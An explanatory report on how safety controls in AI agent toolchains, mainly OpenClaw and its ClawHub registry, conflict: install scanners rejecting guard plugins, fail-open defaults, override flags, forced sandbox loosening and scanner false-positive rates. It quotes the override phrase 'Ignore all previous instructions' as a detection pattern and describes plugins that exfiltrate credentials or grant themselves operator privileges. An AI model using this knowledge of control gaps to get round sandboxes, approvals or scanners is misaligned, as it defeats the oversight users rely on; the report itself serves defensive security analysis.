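# When one safety control blocks another in AI agent toolchains

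## The protections around an AI agent and how they can conflict

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer as well as write text. The model receives a request and chooses a *tool*, a function the program provides for actions such as running a shell command, editing a file or fetching a web page. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. A bad choice can delete files or leak passwords, and an attacker can provoke bad choices by planting instructions in text that the model will read (prompt injection). Developers and users therefore add *controls*, which are mechanisms that prevent, limit or report unsafe actions.

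A *control conflict* is any case in which one control stops, weakens or disables another. For example, a scanner that searches new software for dangerous code may reject a program built only to stop dangerous commands.

Many conflicts involve add-ons. A *plugin* is code loaded into the agent program. A *skill* is a bundle of instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts. Users get both from a *registry*, a public catalogue. ClawHub, for instance, is the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can message through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

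Add-ons need checking because they can do so much. Red Hat (2026), writing about plugins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, notes that some plugin components run shell commands at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything, and that a compromised one could read cloud credentials each time. Plugin scripts run with the user's full permissions and without the model's involvement. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), OpenClaw's plugins run inside the agent's own process, and the project treats them as trusted code. OpenClaw has some permissions that control what plugins may intercept, but its developers warn in *Plugin hooks* that these are "not a sandbox".

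### The example guard, from download to first command

A *guardrail*, or guard, is a control that inspects what an agent is about to do and can stop it. The example guard is an invented plugin that checks every shell command before the agent runs it. It has a list of dangerous command patterns and starts a small helper process to break complicated commands into parts. Its author publishes it on ClawHub, and an OpenClaw user decides to install it.

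The registry scan comes first. ClawHub gives each release an audit status (Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious, Pending or Error) and a separate risk level, which measures how much power the release has when used as intended. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* states, "Powerful behavior is not automatically bad." The audit mainly tests whether that power is disclosed, expected and proportionate. A Review status would be unsurprising for the example guard, even if nothing were wrong with it. After a Review, OpenClaw prints the result and continues the installation, but it refuses any release that ClawHub has blocked.

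The next checks are on the user's own machine. Whoever runs the agent can set an install policy that returns allow, warn or block for each plugin. There may also be an *install scanner*, which examines an add-on's contents before installation. OpenClaw used to have one built in, and *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) described its line-by-line rules, which looked for functions that start other processes. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway and install lifecycle hooks*, the program no longer blocks dangerous code this way, so a user who wants such a scanner has to add it. Cisco's *Plugin scanner*, for example, inspects plugin directories before OpenClaw loads them and flags, among other things, calls that start processes. The example guard's helper depends on such a call. Another option, ClawHub's *Openclaw Security Gate*, is itself a plugin, so it too has to pass through the other controls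 to get installed.

Once loaded, the example guard registers a *hook*, a function that the agent program runs at a fixed point in its cycle. OpenClaw runs this one before each tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and parameters, and it can block the call or pause the agent until the user approves. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, when several plugins use this hook, any block is final and an answer of "don't block" counts as no decision. A lenient guard therefore can't override a strict one's block. Other agents have similar hooks. Docker gives an example configuration that runs a command-checking script before any shell use, and Nous Research's *Event Hooks* describes hooks that can block a call in its Hermes agent.

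Two more controls apply to a command that the guard lets through. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment, often a container, that limits which files and networks a command can reach. A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve or refuse an action. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, explain that the sandbox determines what the agent can touch and the prompt determines when to ask. In OpenClaw, the prompts govern commands that run on the real machine. There are two sets of prompt settings, one in the agent's configuration and one on the machine that runs the command, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says the stricter one applies. If a prompt is required but no interface is available to show it, OpenClaw denies the command by default. The example guard can add restrictions to these controls but can't remove any.

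None of this is unique to OpenClaw. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Of these, 16 had configurable limits on scope, 15 had approval during the run, and 14 had user-written policies.

### Wrong answers, missing answers and ways around them

A *false block* is a block on something legitimate. Scanner developers expect them. When OpenClaw announced automatic scanning of ClawHub skills with the malware-detection service VirusTotal, it told publishers to expect some false positives at first.

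A check can also return no answer, because a server is down or the scanner has crashed. A control that *fails closed* then stops the action, while one that *fails open* lets it through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes failing open to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs low. Among guards for OpenClaw, the plugin in cdot65's *Hook Lifecycle* blocks by default when a scan fails, but Interven by default lets the action through when a scan times out. Interven labels its default "UX-friendly" and the opposite setting "safety-first".

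When a control blocks something the user wants, the user may have an *override flag*, a command-line option that makes a tool proceed despite a block or warning. Flags differ a lot in reach. OpenClaw's `--force` confirms that the user trusts an unfamiliar source (and lets a new copy replace an installed one), but it doesn't get past the install policy. `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` approves every warning the policy raises during that one command, though never a block. An older flag, `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`, no longer does anything. Some guards have a broader switch. ClawHub's *Policy Engine* (2026), a real plugin close to the example guard, has an environment variable for emergency overrides, and anyone who puts such a variable in a shell's start-up file has it on in every later session. (The plugin also fails open on internal errors. It passed its registry scan all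 the same, with both features noted as openly documented design choices, so a guard's path through the registry needn't end in a refusal.)

An *exception* is narrower than an override because it permits one named thing to break one named rule. For example, an entry in OpenClaw's list of pre-approved commands can allow Python to run `safe.py` and leave every other script subject to the usual checks. A *signed exception* carries a cryptographic signature from an authorised party, so a control can verify who granted it and for what. It usually also has an expiry date.

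### Why defenders stack controls

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no single layer of defence is sufficient and recommends independent controls at different layers, so that each covers for the others' failures. Its minimal version for a production agent has five parts, including a safety-trained model with filtered tool output, sandboxed tools, and human review of irreversible actions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies also recommend layered defence in their guidance on agents. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that they do so because components fail and layers avoid a single point of failure.

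Independent protections make a stack more robust, but they can also block one another. The registry, scanner, agent program and guard may all come from different teams, and each team can do its job well without ever testing against the others' products. A scanner designed to catch plugins that start processes and intercept the agent's actions may also catch a guard, which needs to do both.

Researchers had already found similar conflicts among protections for machine-learning models. Szyller (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined techniques for proving who owns a model with training that limits what it reveals about individual records, and with training that hardens it against deceptive inputs. Several pairs conflicted, and no setting kept both protections working well. A follow-up, *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without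 Conflicts* (2024), offers a procedure for predicting such conflicts from their underlying causes, and handles larger combinations by checking them pair by pair. These defences are inside a model, so the findings don't carry over directly to scanners and sandboxes, but the pairwise method helps estimate how much checking a toolchain would need. Five controls make ten pairs, or twenty if each direction is counted separately, as it should be in a toolchain because a scanner that rejects a guard is a different fault from a guard that blocks a scanner.

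### Refusal, interference and forced loosening

Control conflicts in agent toolchains take three forms.

*Refusal* means that one control keeps another out. An install scanner detects a process-starting call next to a list of destructive commands in the example guard and blocks the installation, leaving the user without the guard. The list was there so that the guard could recognise those commands.

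With *interference*, both controls are in place but one keeps the other from working. Suppose the example guard sends unfamiliar commands to its author's server for a verdict, and a company then moves its agents into a container with no outbound network access, a reasonable precaution against data theft. The guard can then no longer get verdicts. If it fails closed, the agent can't run any unfamiliar command. If it fails open, those commands run unchecked while the guard still appears in the list of installed plugins, which makes this the hardest conflict to notice.

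*Forced loosening* happens when one control works only if somebody relaxes another. Suppose the example guard's helper exists only on the real machine and can't check anything inside the sandbox, so the setup instructions tell the user to turn the sandbox off. The user gains a check on command patterns but loses a boundary that held whether or not a command matched any pattern, which may well be a bad trade. The loosening can also spread further than the user intended. When someone switches OpenClaw to its no-approval mode, it also starts Claude's command-line agent with that agent's own permission prompts bypassed.

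In a control conflict, a protection is missing, or will be, even when the user obeys every control. Much of what annoys users doesn't meet this definition. A sandbox that stops a developer from downloading a library blocks ordinary work, but if the developer accepts the block, every protection is still running. The frustration may be just as great as in a conflict, and so may the temptation to switch something off. A practitioner's post on DEV Community describes users who respond to a blocked action by turning off the sandbox, enabling elevated mode or changing the approval settings, often without knowing which layer was responsible. Controls can also disagree without being in conflict. If the example guard permits a command and the permission prompt leads the user to refuse it, the stack has worked as intended.

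### From a false block to a missed threat

The worry about control conflicts goes beyond the one guard that fails to install. It rests on a causal claim with four steps:

1. Controls produce false blocks, including blocks on other controls.
2. Users get past these blocks by overriding them, often with a tool broader than the case requires.
3. Overriding becomes routine, so that users do it without examining what the control has blocked.
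4. A real threat arrives, the control blocks it correctly, and the user overrides that block too.

Each step could fail on its own. False blocks might be rare. Users might give up on the plugin or ask for an exception instead of overriding. Or they might override often but still read every warning.

Control conflicts particularly strain the middle of the chain. A user who overrides the scanner to install the example guard makes the right decision and is better protected, but also learns that the scanner's blocks are mistakes and that the flag fixes them. Wang and colleagues describe a related drift in permission prompts, where each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do and no mechanism narrows it again. They argue this from how the products work and do not measure how users' behaviour changes over time.

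The last step depends on the *override rate*, the share of blocks or warnings that users override, counted on real threats alone. Suppose a scanner blocks 90 of every 100 malicious plugins. If users override one in ten of those blocks, 81 plugins stay out, but if they override nine in ten, only 9 do, even though the scanner is just as accurate. A high override rate across all blocks is much weaker evidence that the protection is failing, because users who override 95% of blocks might be overriding only false alarms.

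At least one published vulnerability matches this last step. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw's plugin installer failed open when a security scan failed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026), attackers could exploit this to get untrusted plugins installed "when operators proceed despite visible scan warnings". This shows that an attack was possible, which is weaker evidence than a recorded attack.

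## Why install scanners reject legitimate guardrails

An install scanner can flag a guardrail for capabilities that resemble those of malware, or for the attack text that the guardrail stores for comparison. A scanner that works by matching text flags both.

### How a static scanner reaches a verdict

A *static* scanner examines a plugin's files without running them. OpenClaw's former built-in scanner is a good example because all of it fits in a single 441-line file. OpenClaw added it in security commit #9806.

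The scanner first collects up to 500 files. It reads only JavaScript and TypeScript, so it never opens shell scripts, Python programs or a skill's written instructions. It skips any file larger than 1 MB. It also skips hidden folders and the folder of downloaded dependencies, unless the plugin names a file there as its starting point.

The scanner then checks the text against eight rules, each built on a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters. Four rules check one line at a time and four check the whole file. Some also require a second pattern to appear somewhere in the file. For example, the rule for starting processes matches names such as `exec`, `spawn` and `execFileSync` followed by an opening bracket, but only if the file also contains `child_process`, the name of the JavaScript module that starts other programs.

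Every match then gets the severity of its rule, either "warn" or "critical", regardless of what the matched line does. ClawHub's static analysis has a rule with the same wording. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Shield* page shows a critical finding for a monitoring plugin because one line runs `openclaw cron list`, which lists the agent's scheduled jobs. A line that ran a command fetched from a stranger's server would get the same rating.

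The scan ends with a verdict. In the original version, a critical finding produced a warning with a file name and line number, but the installation continued, as it did if the scanner crashed. A later version blocked the installation instead. In *Security Gates With No Keys*, Wu Long reproduces the message that one user saw, which listed a single process-starting call followed by a notice that OpenClaw had blocked the plugin.

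*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that scanners turn findings into verdicts. Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill on any finding rated high or critical. It can consult a language model, but the model can only add findings or raise their severity, so it can't clear a mistaken match on a guard. NVIDIA's SkillSpector adds up the severities, multiplies the total if the skill contains executable scripts, and advises against installation above a threshold. In its fuller mode, a language model first discards findings that it can't confirm. ClawHub's own engine uses its matches to label a skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Any of these schemes can penalize a guard. One call to a helper process may be enough for Cisco's scanner to block it, and a long list of attack patterns can raise its SkillSpector total.

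### Running the example guard through the rules

The version of the example guard that queries its author's server about unfamiliar commands would trigger five of OpenClaw's eight rules if all its code were in one file.

| Rule | Severity | Text that matches | Why the example guard has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting processes | Critical | `exec(`, `spawn(` and similar, in a file containing `child_process` | It starts a helper to break up complicated commands |
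| Dynamic code | Critical | `eval(` or `new Function(` | Its list of dangerous commands includes `eval(` |
| Credential harvesting | Critical | `process.env`, in a file that also contains `fetch`, `post` or `http.request` | It reads its server password from an environment variable and sends commands to the server |
| Possible data theft | Warn | `readFile`, in a file with the same network words | It loads its settings from disk |
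| Crypto-mining | Critical | `xmrig`, `coinhive` and similar | Its list includes `xmrig`, a mining program that it should stop |

The process rule flags both safer and riskier ways of starting a program. dcg-guard, an OpenClaw plugin that blocks commands such as `rm -rf ~` and `git push --force`, can pass a command to a separate checking program. According to Implexa's *DCG Guard*, it does this with `execFileSync` so that no shell interprets the suspicious text. This is safer than `execSync`, which does use a shell, but the rule flags both. The rule can even fire when no process starts, because `exec` is also the name of the JavaScript method for applying regular expressions, which guards use often.

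The credential rule requires two patterns to match, but they can be unrelated. Looking up the user's home folder through `process.env` matches one, and the word "post" matches the other, even in a comment about a "post-install check".

Programs sometimes have a legitimate reason to send a credential over the network. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports that three scanner rules repeatedly flagged this as theft when a skill read its own API key (a password for an online service) and called its own service. The maintainers consider this a systematic false positive. But they accepted a finding from a fourth rule, also named for data exfiltration, as genuine and fixed it, so ignoring every rule of that type would have missed a real problem.

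In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues report that the most common static finding on ClawHub was starting processes, which appeared on 1,428 of 67,453 skills, followed by access to credentials in environment variables, on 1,298. Crypto-mining references appeared on only 29, but they were among the few findings that the static analysis ranked as malicious. The example guard's most serious finding could therefore come from the entry that protects its users from miners.

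### Detectors contain what they detect

OpenClaw's scanner would have flagged its own source file. The file contains `coinhive` and `xmrig` in the mining rule, `child_process` in a message to the user, and a call to `.exec(` that applies each rule to each line. Those matches would produce two critical findings, even though the scanner doesn't mine cryptocurrency or start any processes.

Install scanners find more to flag in a guard with more detection patterns. openclaw-sec-plus, by the ClawHub user lockdown56, checks an agent's input and tool calls for prompt injection, dangerous commands, leaked secrets and other problems. ClawHub's *Openclaw Sec* page lists 11 places where static rules matched. Five are in test files, three in files of detection patterns, and two in the documentation. Only one is in the guard's working code, where a file reads an environment variable and also sends data.

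ClawHub has a second reviewer, a language model that marks each static finding as expected or unexpected for that plugin. Its answers vary, even for two security plugins that matched the same rule, "ignore-previous-instructions". For openclaw-sec-plus, it marked the match as unexpected and attributed it to the way the plugin rewrites the model's instructions after a block. The match seems more likely to come from the documentation, which quotes "Ignore all previous instructions" in a list of attacks that the plugin detects. For Jellyfish, according to ClawHub's *Jellyfish Security Plugin* (2026), the reviewer identified the phrase as part of the detection logic, marked the match as expected and judged the plugin benign with high confidence.

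Documentation can also get a scanner flagged. ClawHub's *Minduploadedcrab Skillguard* (2026) records that the scanner of that name was rated suspicious partly because its instructions contained a prompt-injection marker. But ClawHub's *skill-guard w Snyk Agent Scan* explains that the attack-like wording in that skill is only an example of what the scanner looks for.

Defensive text that the model should obey is a harder case. ClawHub reviewed a skill for securing an agent's workspace. The skill's template calls its rules "non-negotiable" and gives them priority over conflicting instructions from other skills. An attacker would write much the same thing. The review listed this wording under goal hijacking, though only as an informational note.

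Scanners also reject themselves and one another. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes a test of Skill Defender, a scanner from ClawHub. Skill Defender rated itself dangerous, with 20 findings, because its reference files contained the patterns it searches for. It also gave a clean verdict to a skill that Snyk had written to send the computer's name to a remote server. Snyk sells a competing scanner and had an incentive to pick an embarrassing example, but the same kind of false alarm appears elsewhere. agentskill.sh's *skill-security-scanner* (2026) page gives that scanner a security score of 0 out of 100. Both of its critical findings come from a table row that lists `eval()` and `exec()` among the things the scanner detects.

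ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* suggests that these aren't freak cases. It took the five skills that each of eight scanners ranked as most dangerous. None of the 40 results was malicious, and 12 were security tools, including all five from a scanner called caterpillar. AI agents did the classifying, so individual labels may be wrong. The scanners also ran without their language-model features, which makes this a test of pattern matching alone.

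Antivirus products can flag one another's signature files for the same reason, a problem Snyk calls the "Antivirus Paradox". A signature is a sequence of bytes taken from known malware, so if one product stores its signatures unencrypted, another may mistake the file for an infection. Encrypting the file avoids this, but a guard's author has less freedom to encrypt the guard's patterns. OpenClaw's scanner also had rules against long runs of encoded characters and against large encoded blocks next to a decoding call. A guard that hid its patterns could get a warning instead of a critical finding, and human reviewers would no longer be able to read the patterns.

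Some scanners skip their own files instead. *skulk-skill-scanner* does this by default "to reduce self-scan noise". This doesn't solve the problem with other people's scanners, and it means a default scan won't detect tampering with the scanner itself.

### Static rules and a model judge OpenClaw Guardian

OpenClaw Guardian intercepts an agent's shell commands and file changes. When a command or change matches its blacklist, it asks a language model whether the user requested the action. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guardian* page lists three critical static findings against it: starting processes, dynamic code, and environment variables combined with network traffic. The example guard would trigger all three. All 66 antivirus engines that checked Guardian through VirusTotal passed it, though.

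ClawHub's language-model reviewer had reached a different conclusion in February, rating the plugin benign with medium confidence (*OpenClaw Guardian*, 2026). It examined much the same behaviour as the static rules, but checked whether each part suited the plugin's purpose. Guardian uses the user's model credentials because its voting depends on a model, and it intercepts tool calls because a safety gate has to act at that point. The reviewer did warn that Guardian would send recent conversation to the model provider.

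A later model-based review was less favourable. Guardian reads the last three user messages to find out what the user asked for. The function that fetches them receives the current conversation's identifier but doesn't use it, and instead opens the newest conversation file. Permission to delete something in one chat could therefore help to approve a deletion in another. The package also seemed incomplete. Its code referred to files in a folder that was missing, and a settings file contained the text "404: Not Found", so the guard might not load. Some of these faults may have appeared after version 1.0.1, the version the February review covered.

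None of the three static findings identifies these faults. Pattern matching can detect that a plugin reads files and contacts a server, but not that it has read the wrong conversation, which is the mistake most likely to let a destructive command through.

### Good reasons to distrust a guard

Exempting guards from review would be dangerous, even though the findings against them often look silly. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25454 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) notes that a guard has the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw itself. The guard can also read every command, including any password in it. A guard is an excellent disguise for malicious code, because users expect it to ask for broad access and may relax once it is running.

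At least one attacker has disguised malware as a security scanner. Snyk found that SkillGuard, which the ClawHub user c-goro had published as a scanner for skills, tried to install a payload under the pretext of updating its definitions. The pretext was plausible because real scanners do download new definitions. One of SkillGuard's scripts opened a remote connection to the machine and sent credential files to an outside server. According to Snyk, hundreds of users had installed SkillGuard before ClawHub removed it.

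Other packages are concerning, though there is no proof that they are malicious. ClawHub examined a "security scanner" that contained no scanner and told users to run a command that downloads and executes code from elsewhere. TinkerClaw Shell Security offers to classify shell commands, but one of its scripts edits OpenClaw's source code, removes a hook and rebuilds the program, according to ClawHub's *TinkerClaw Shell Security*. Users would hardly expect this from a command classifier, and the change could affect how every other tool runs.

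Guards that look honest can also deserve a warning. ClawHub's *DCG Guard* audit advises users not to run dcg-guard's installer as supplied. The installer downloads a script from GitHub and executes it immediately, without checking it or pinning it to a version. Anyone who gained control of that GitHub project could run code on every new user's machine. The documentation also describes a setting that turns the guard off and another that specifies where the checking program is, but the active code ignores both. The guard also lets commands through if the checking program crashes or takes too long. The documentation discloses this, on the grounds that a guard should never freeze the agent, but it also promises to "hard-block" dangerous commands.

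The audit has weak points too. Eight of its 12 findings concern the same download-and-run installation, so the count makes the plugin look worse than it is. Another is that safe commands pass without the agent knowing the guard exists, which is normal for a guard. But the complaint about the installer is sound, and none of the 52 antivirus engines that scanned the plugin flagged the problem.

blasrodri's ClawGuard is a stronger case. (Several unrelated plugins share that name.) This one limits an agent's spending and scans for leaks of sensitive data, and OpenClaw's *@blasrodri/clawguard* audit finds that it mostly does what it promises. However, it comes with a setup helper that writes directly to the files where OpenClaw records what each device may do. The helper grants two operator privileges and empties the list of requests awaiting approval, without asking the user. Here the guard weakens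 another control, so a block on the helper would be correct.

Static analysis and 62 antivirus engines found nothing wrong with blasrodri's ClawGuard. The helper edits a settings file, as many harmless programs do, and is dangerous only because of which file it edits. The ClawGuard by stardreaming did trigger the rules for process starting and prompt injection, but ClawHub's more serious criticism was that the plugin overstates its protection and calls an outside module that can change its later decisions.

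openclaw-sec-plus also looks less innocent once its test files are set aside. After installation, a script edits OpenClaw's configuration so that the guard loads automatically in future sessions. The plugin can also exempt listed owners from every check. ClawHub's reviewer raised both points, and the first would justify a warning even if all 11 static matches were meaningless.

A guard that does very little, however, can easily pass a static scan. ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill* (2026) page shows no static findings for a plugin that claims to check shell commands against configurable rules. The model-based reviewer found only a fixed policy that sends commands to a sandbox, without the confirmation step, repetition limit or decision log that the plugin advertised. A pattern list would have made the guard more useful, but the static scan might have flagged it.

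Yang, Ying and colleagues classify skills by intent as well as harm, and call a skill "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could do damage. dcg-guard's installer and blasrodri's setup helper seem to fit this category. The six detectors in their study don't explicitly separate risky skills from malicious ones, and a recurring error was treating a vulnerability or a gap in the documentation as an attack. A user who sees only "blocked" can't tell whether the scanner found malware, a careless installer or a phrase in a test file.

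### What a scanner would need to know

A plugin's files contain some of the information needed to tell whether matched text is an instruction that will run or an example that the program only stores. Cisco's plugin scanner parses JavaScript into its grammatical structure, which makes it possible to distinguish a call to `eval` from the word `eval` inside a list. That could clear many of the matches in openclaw-sec-plus. But a scanner can't treat all stored text as safe, because a program can keep an attack as text and execute it later. It also can't safely skip test folders, since an installation script could run a file from one of them.

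A scanner also has to determine where commands come from and where data goes. A fixed command that lists scheduled jobs is different from one that arrives over the network, and sending a key to the service that issued it is different from sending it to a stranger. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses pattern matches only to select passages for a language model, which by default receives 500 characters on either side of each match. That is often enough to recognise a list of forbidden commands, but it may not be enough to follow a password from one file to another.

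Yang, Ying and colleagues found that false alarms often arise when a detector flags a sensitive operation without considering whether the skill has a legitimate use for it. Koc and colleagues argue that whether to trust a skill depends on how its declared purpose relates to the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works. Starting a process makes sense for the example guard but would be odd for a recipe finder.

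A plugin's stated purpose can also mislead a scanner, because plugin authors write their own descriptions. The stated purpose of c-goro's SkillGuard was as respectable as Jellyfish's. Yang, Ying and colleagues also found detectors in which a language model detected a threat and then classified it as harmless. A scanner therefore has to check whether the code contains the advertised protections and whether the plugin does anything they don't require, such as granting itself operator privileges.

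The files don't contain the remaining facts, which include who published the plugin, whether that person controls the servers it contacts, and whether the user wants a guard with these powers. Even a perfect reading of the dcg-guard package would miss some code, because the installer fetches whatever script is on GitHub when someone runs it.

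## How often scanners raise false alarms and disagree

"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless plugins that a scanner flags, usually called the *false positive rate*, or the share of a scanner's flags that are wrong. A scanner can do well on the first measure and very badly on the second because harmless plugins vastly outnumber malicious ones. Measuring either requires knowing which plugins are harmless, and few studies have checked more than a few hundred by hand. Nearly all the published figures are for skills.

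### Flag rates on the marketplaces

For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own reports marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Rates also varied widely by scanner within ClawHub, where OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined and Cisco's flagged 16.7%.

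Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of these. All five flagged just 33.

The researchers then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when considered alongside the GitHub projects they came from. They started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. Both Cisco's scanner, at high or critical severity, and the researchers' own scanner, based on GPT-5.3, had flagged the skill in each pair. The researchers removed ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub project attached, and skills in a repository's top folder. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download 2,887. A language model compared each skill with its project's documentation and code, and judged whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, stayed suspicious.

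That is a large drop for skills that two scanners had already agreed on, but it doesn't show that the other 99.48% were harmless. To stay in the suspicious group, a skill had to match its repository, the repository had to look suspicious, and the model had to decide that it wasn't a security tool. A malicious skill hidden in a respectable but unrelated project would drop out, and a fake scanner like c-goro's SkillGuard might too. The model also saw at most 200 lines of each project's documentation and 100 lines from each of three files.

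Two researchers set out to manually review 20 randomly chosen repositories, but two had disappeared. They judged the remaining 18 benign. If 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have contained no malicious ones about one time in 20. The study is good evidence that most of these flags were false alarms, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 0.52%.

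### Three scanners on one registry

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills from a 31 May 2026 snapshot, which they released as the ClawHub Security Signals dataset. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, static analysis 6.6% and NVIDIA's SkillSpector 48.7%. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged.

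They also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance. Two scanners that each flag very little will agree on most skills simply because both pass them. If p_o is the share of skills on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each one flags, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer on 87.4% of skills, but chance alone would produce agreement on 86.7%. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is 0.054. The other two pairs of scanners scored 0.045 and 0.082.

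These figures overstate how much the scanners disagreed, because SkillSpector flags about seven times as many skills as either of the others. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged (3,511 of 4,434), yet the overlap between the two was 10.4%. If it had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have risen to only 13.5% and kappa to only 0.14. SkillSpector also flagged 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, so the 81.9% figure is mostly due to one scanner flagging half the registry. VirusTotal and static analysis flag at similar rates, which makes them a fairer comparison, and their overlap is only 6.5%.

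Scanners can disagree without either being wrong, because they check for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive authority. One skill in the dataset copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's logged-in desktop session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, and ClawHub's final review rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, since the skill has a lot of authority and discloses it.

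A company can also be right to block a skill that every scanner has correctly passed, because a skill can break company policy without being malware. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) found 705 skills that ClawHub's three scanners and its final review all rated clean, although the skills' instructions include actions that many companies forbid, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. They checked 100 by hand, confirmed the action in 92 and found no sign of malice in those. One publisher was responsible for 506 of the 705, and Taneja and Weber work for a company that develops a control for such actions.

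Agreement between scanners doesn't prove that they are right, either. Two scanners with similar rules for calls that start processes will both flag the example guard, so the second flag adds almost no information.

The ClawHub dataset can't show which scanner was right. Its final labels are automated, and GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them after receiving the scanners' results. Koc and Erichsen work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and the other four authors work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Both organisations have an interest in the paper's conclusion that the scanners complement one another. The flag counts are easier to trust because anyone can recompute them from the public data.

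### Scanners against labelled skills

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two annotators judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators marked a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a lower bar than malice. Of the skills they considered fine, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged about 19%, VirusTotal 15% and static analysis 5%. Of the skills they marked, the same scanners had flagged 61%, 25% and 22%, respectively. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files matched an archived copy exactly, so the rates may differ across the whole registry.

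Yang, Ying and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They counted a skill as blocked if it met the scanner's blocking rule or, if the scanner had none, a threshold they set. They ran some scanners with several language models. The table shows some of the results.

| Scanner | Harmless skills blocked | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 0% | 92.6% |
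| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 12.0% | 63.9% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 17.3% | 48.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 5.8% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| skillscan-security | 50.4% | 14.9% |

Skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of harmless skills with one language model and 30.8% with another, with nothing else changed. Knowing only a product's name is therefore little help in predicting how many false blocks it will produce.

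The choice of harmless skills matters at least as much. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false positives for its scanner on 270 harmless skills, but the test set's developers had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious. The paper acknowledges that real skills, which routinely start programs and use the network, would be a harder test. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites false positive rates of 42.4% for SkillSpector and 84.0% for Skill Scanner on a set of skills presumed benign. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested their own tool, SkillGate, on 1,500 benign files and report a rate of 1.1%, compared with 50.4% for a competitor called ClawVet. There is probably no single false positive rate for agent skills.

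Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran four of them three times each on the same skills with the same settings. On a set of real skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious (some of them wrongly), AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs for 64% of skills, SkillSpector's for 57% and Cisco's for 16%. On another set, the verdict from Cisco's scanner changed for only 1.2%. Scanning again might therefore clear a false block, but it could also let a malicious skill through.

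### Most flags can be wrong even when the scanner is good

Suppose a registry has 10,000 plugins, of which 30, or 0.3%, are malicious. ClawHub's automated review rated the same share malicious in the data from Koc and colleagues. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious plugins and flags 10% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 30 malicious plugins, it flags 27.
- Of the 9,970 harmless plugins, it flags 997.
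- It raises 1,024 flags in total, and 27 of them, or 2.6%, are right.

In general, if p is the share of plugins that are malicious, s the share of malicious plugins that the scanner catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. On this registry, only about 4% of the flags raised by skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, the best-balanced scanner in the table, would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, a scanner that caught 27 malicious plugins could flag only 27 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.27%.

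*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports similar numbers from a real search. A first pass over 98,380 skills, using text patterns and a language model, selected 4,287 for closer study. The researchers observed how these behaved when run and confirmed 157 of them (3.7%) as malicious. They then rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed skills and estimated that they had missed about 78 more, which would raise the share to 5.5%.

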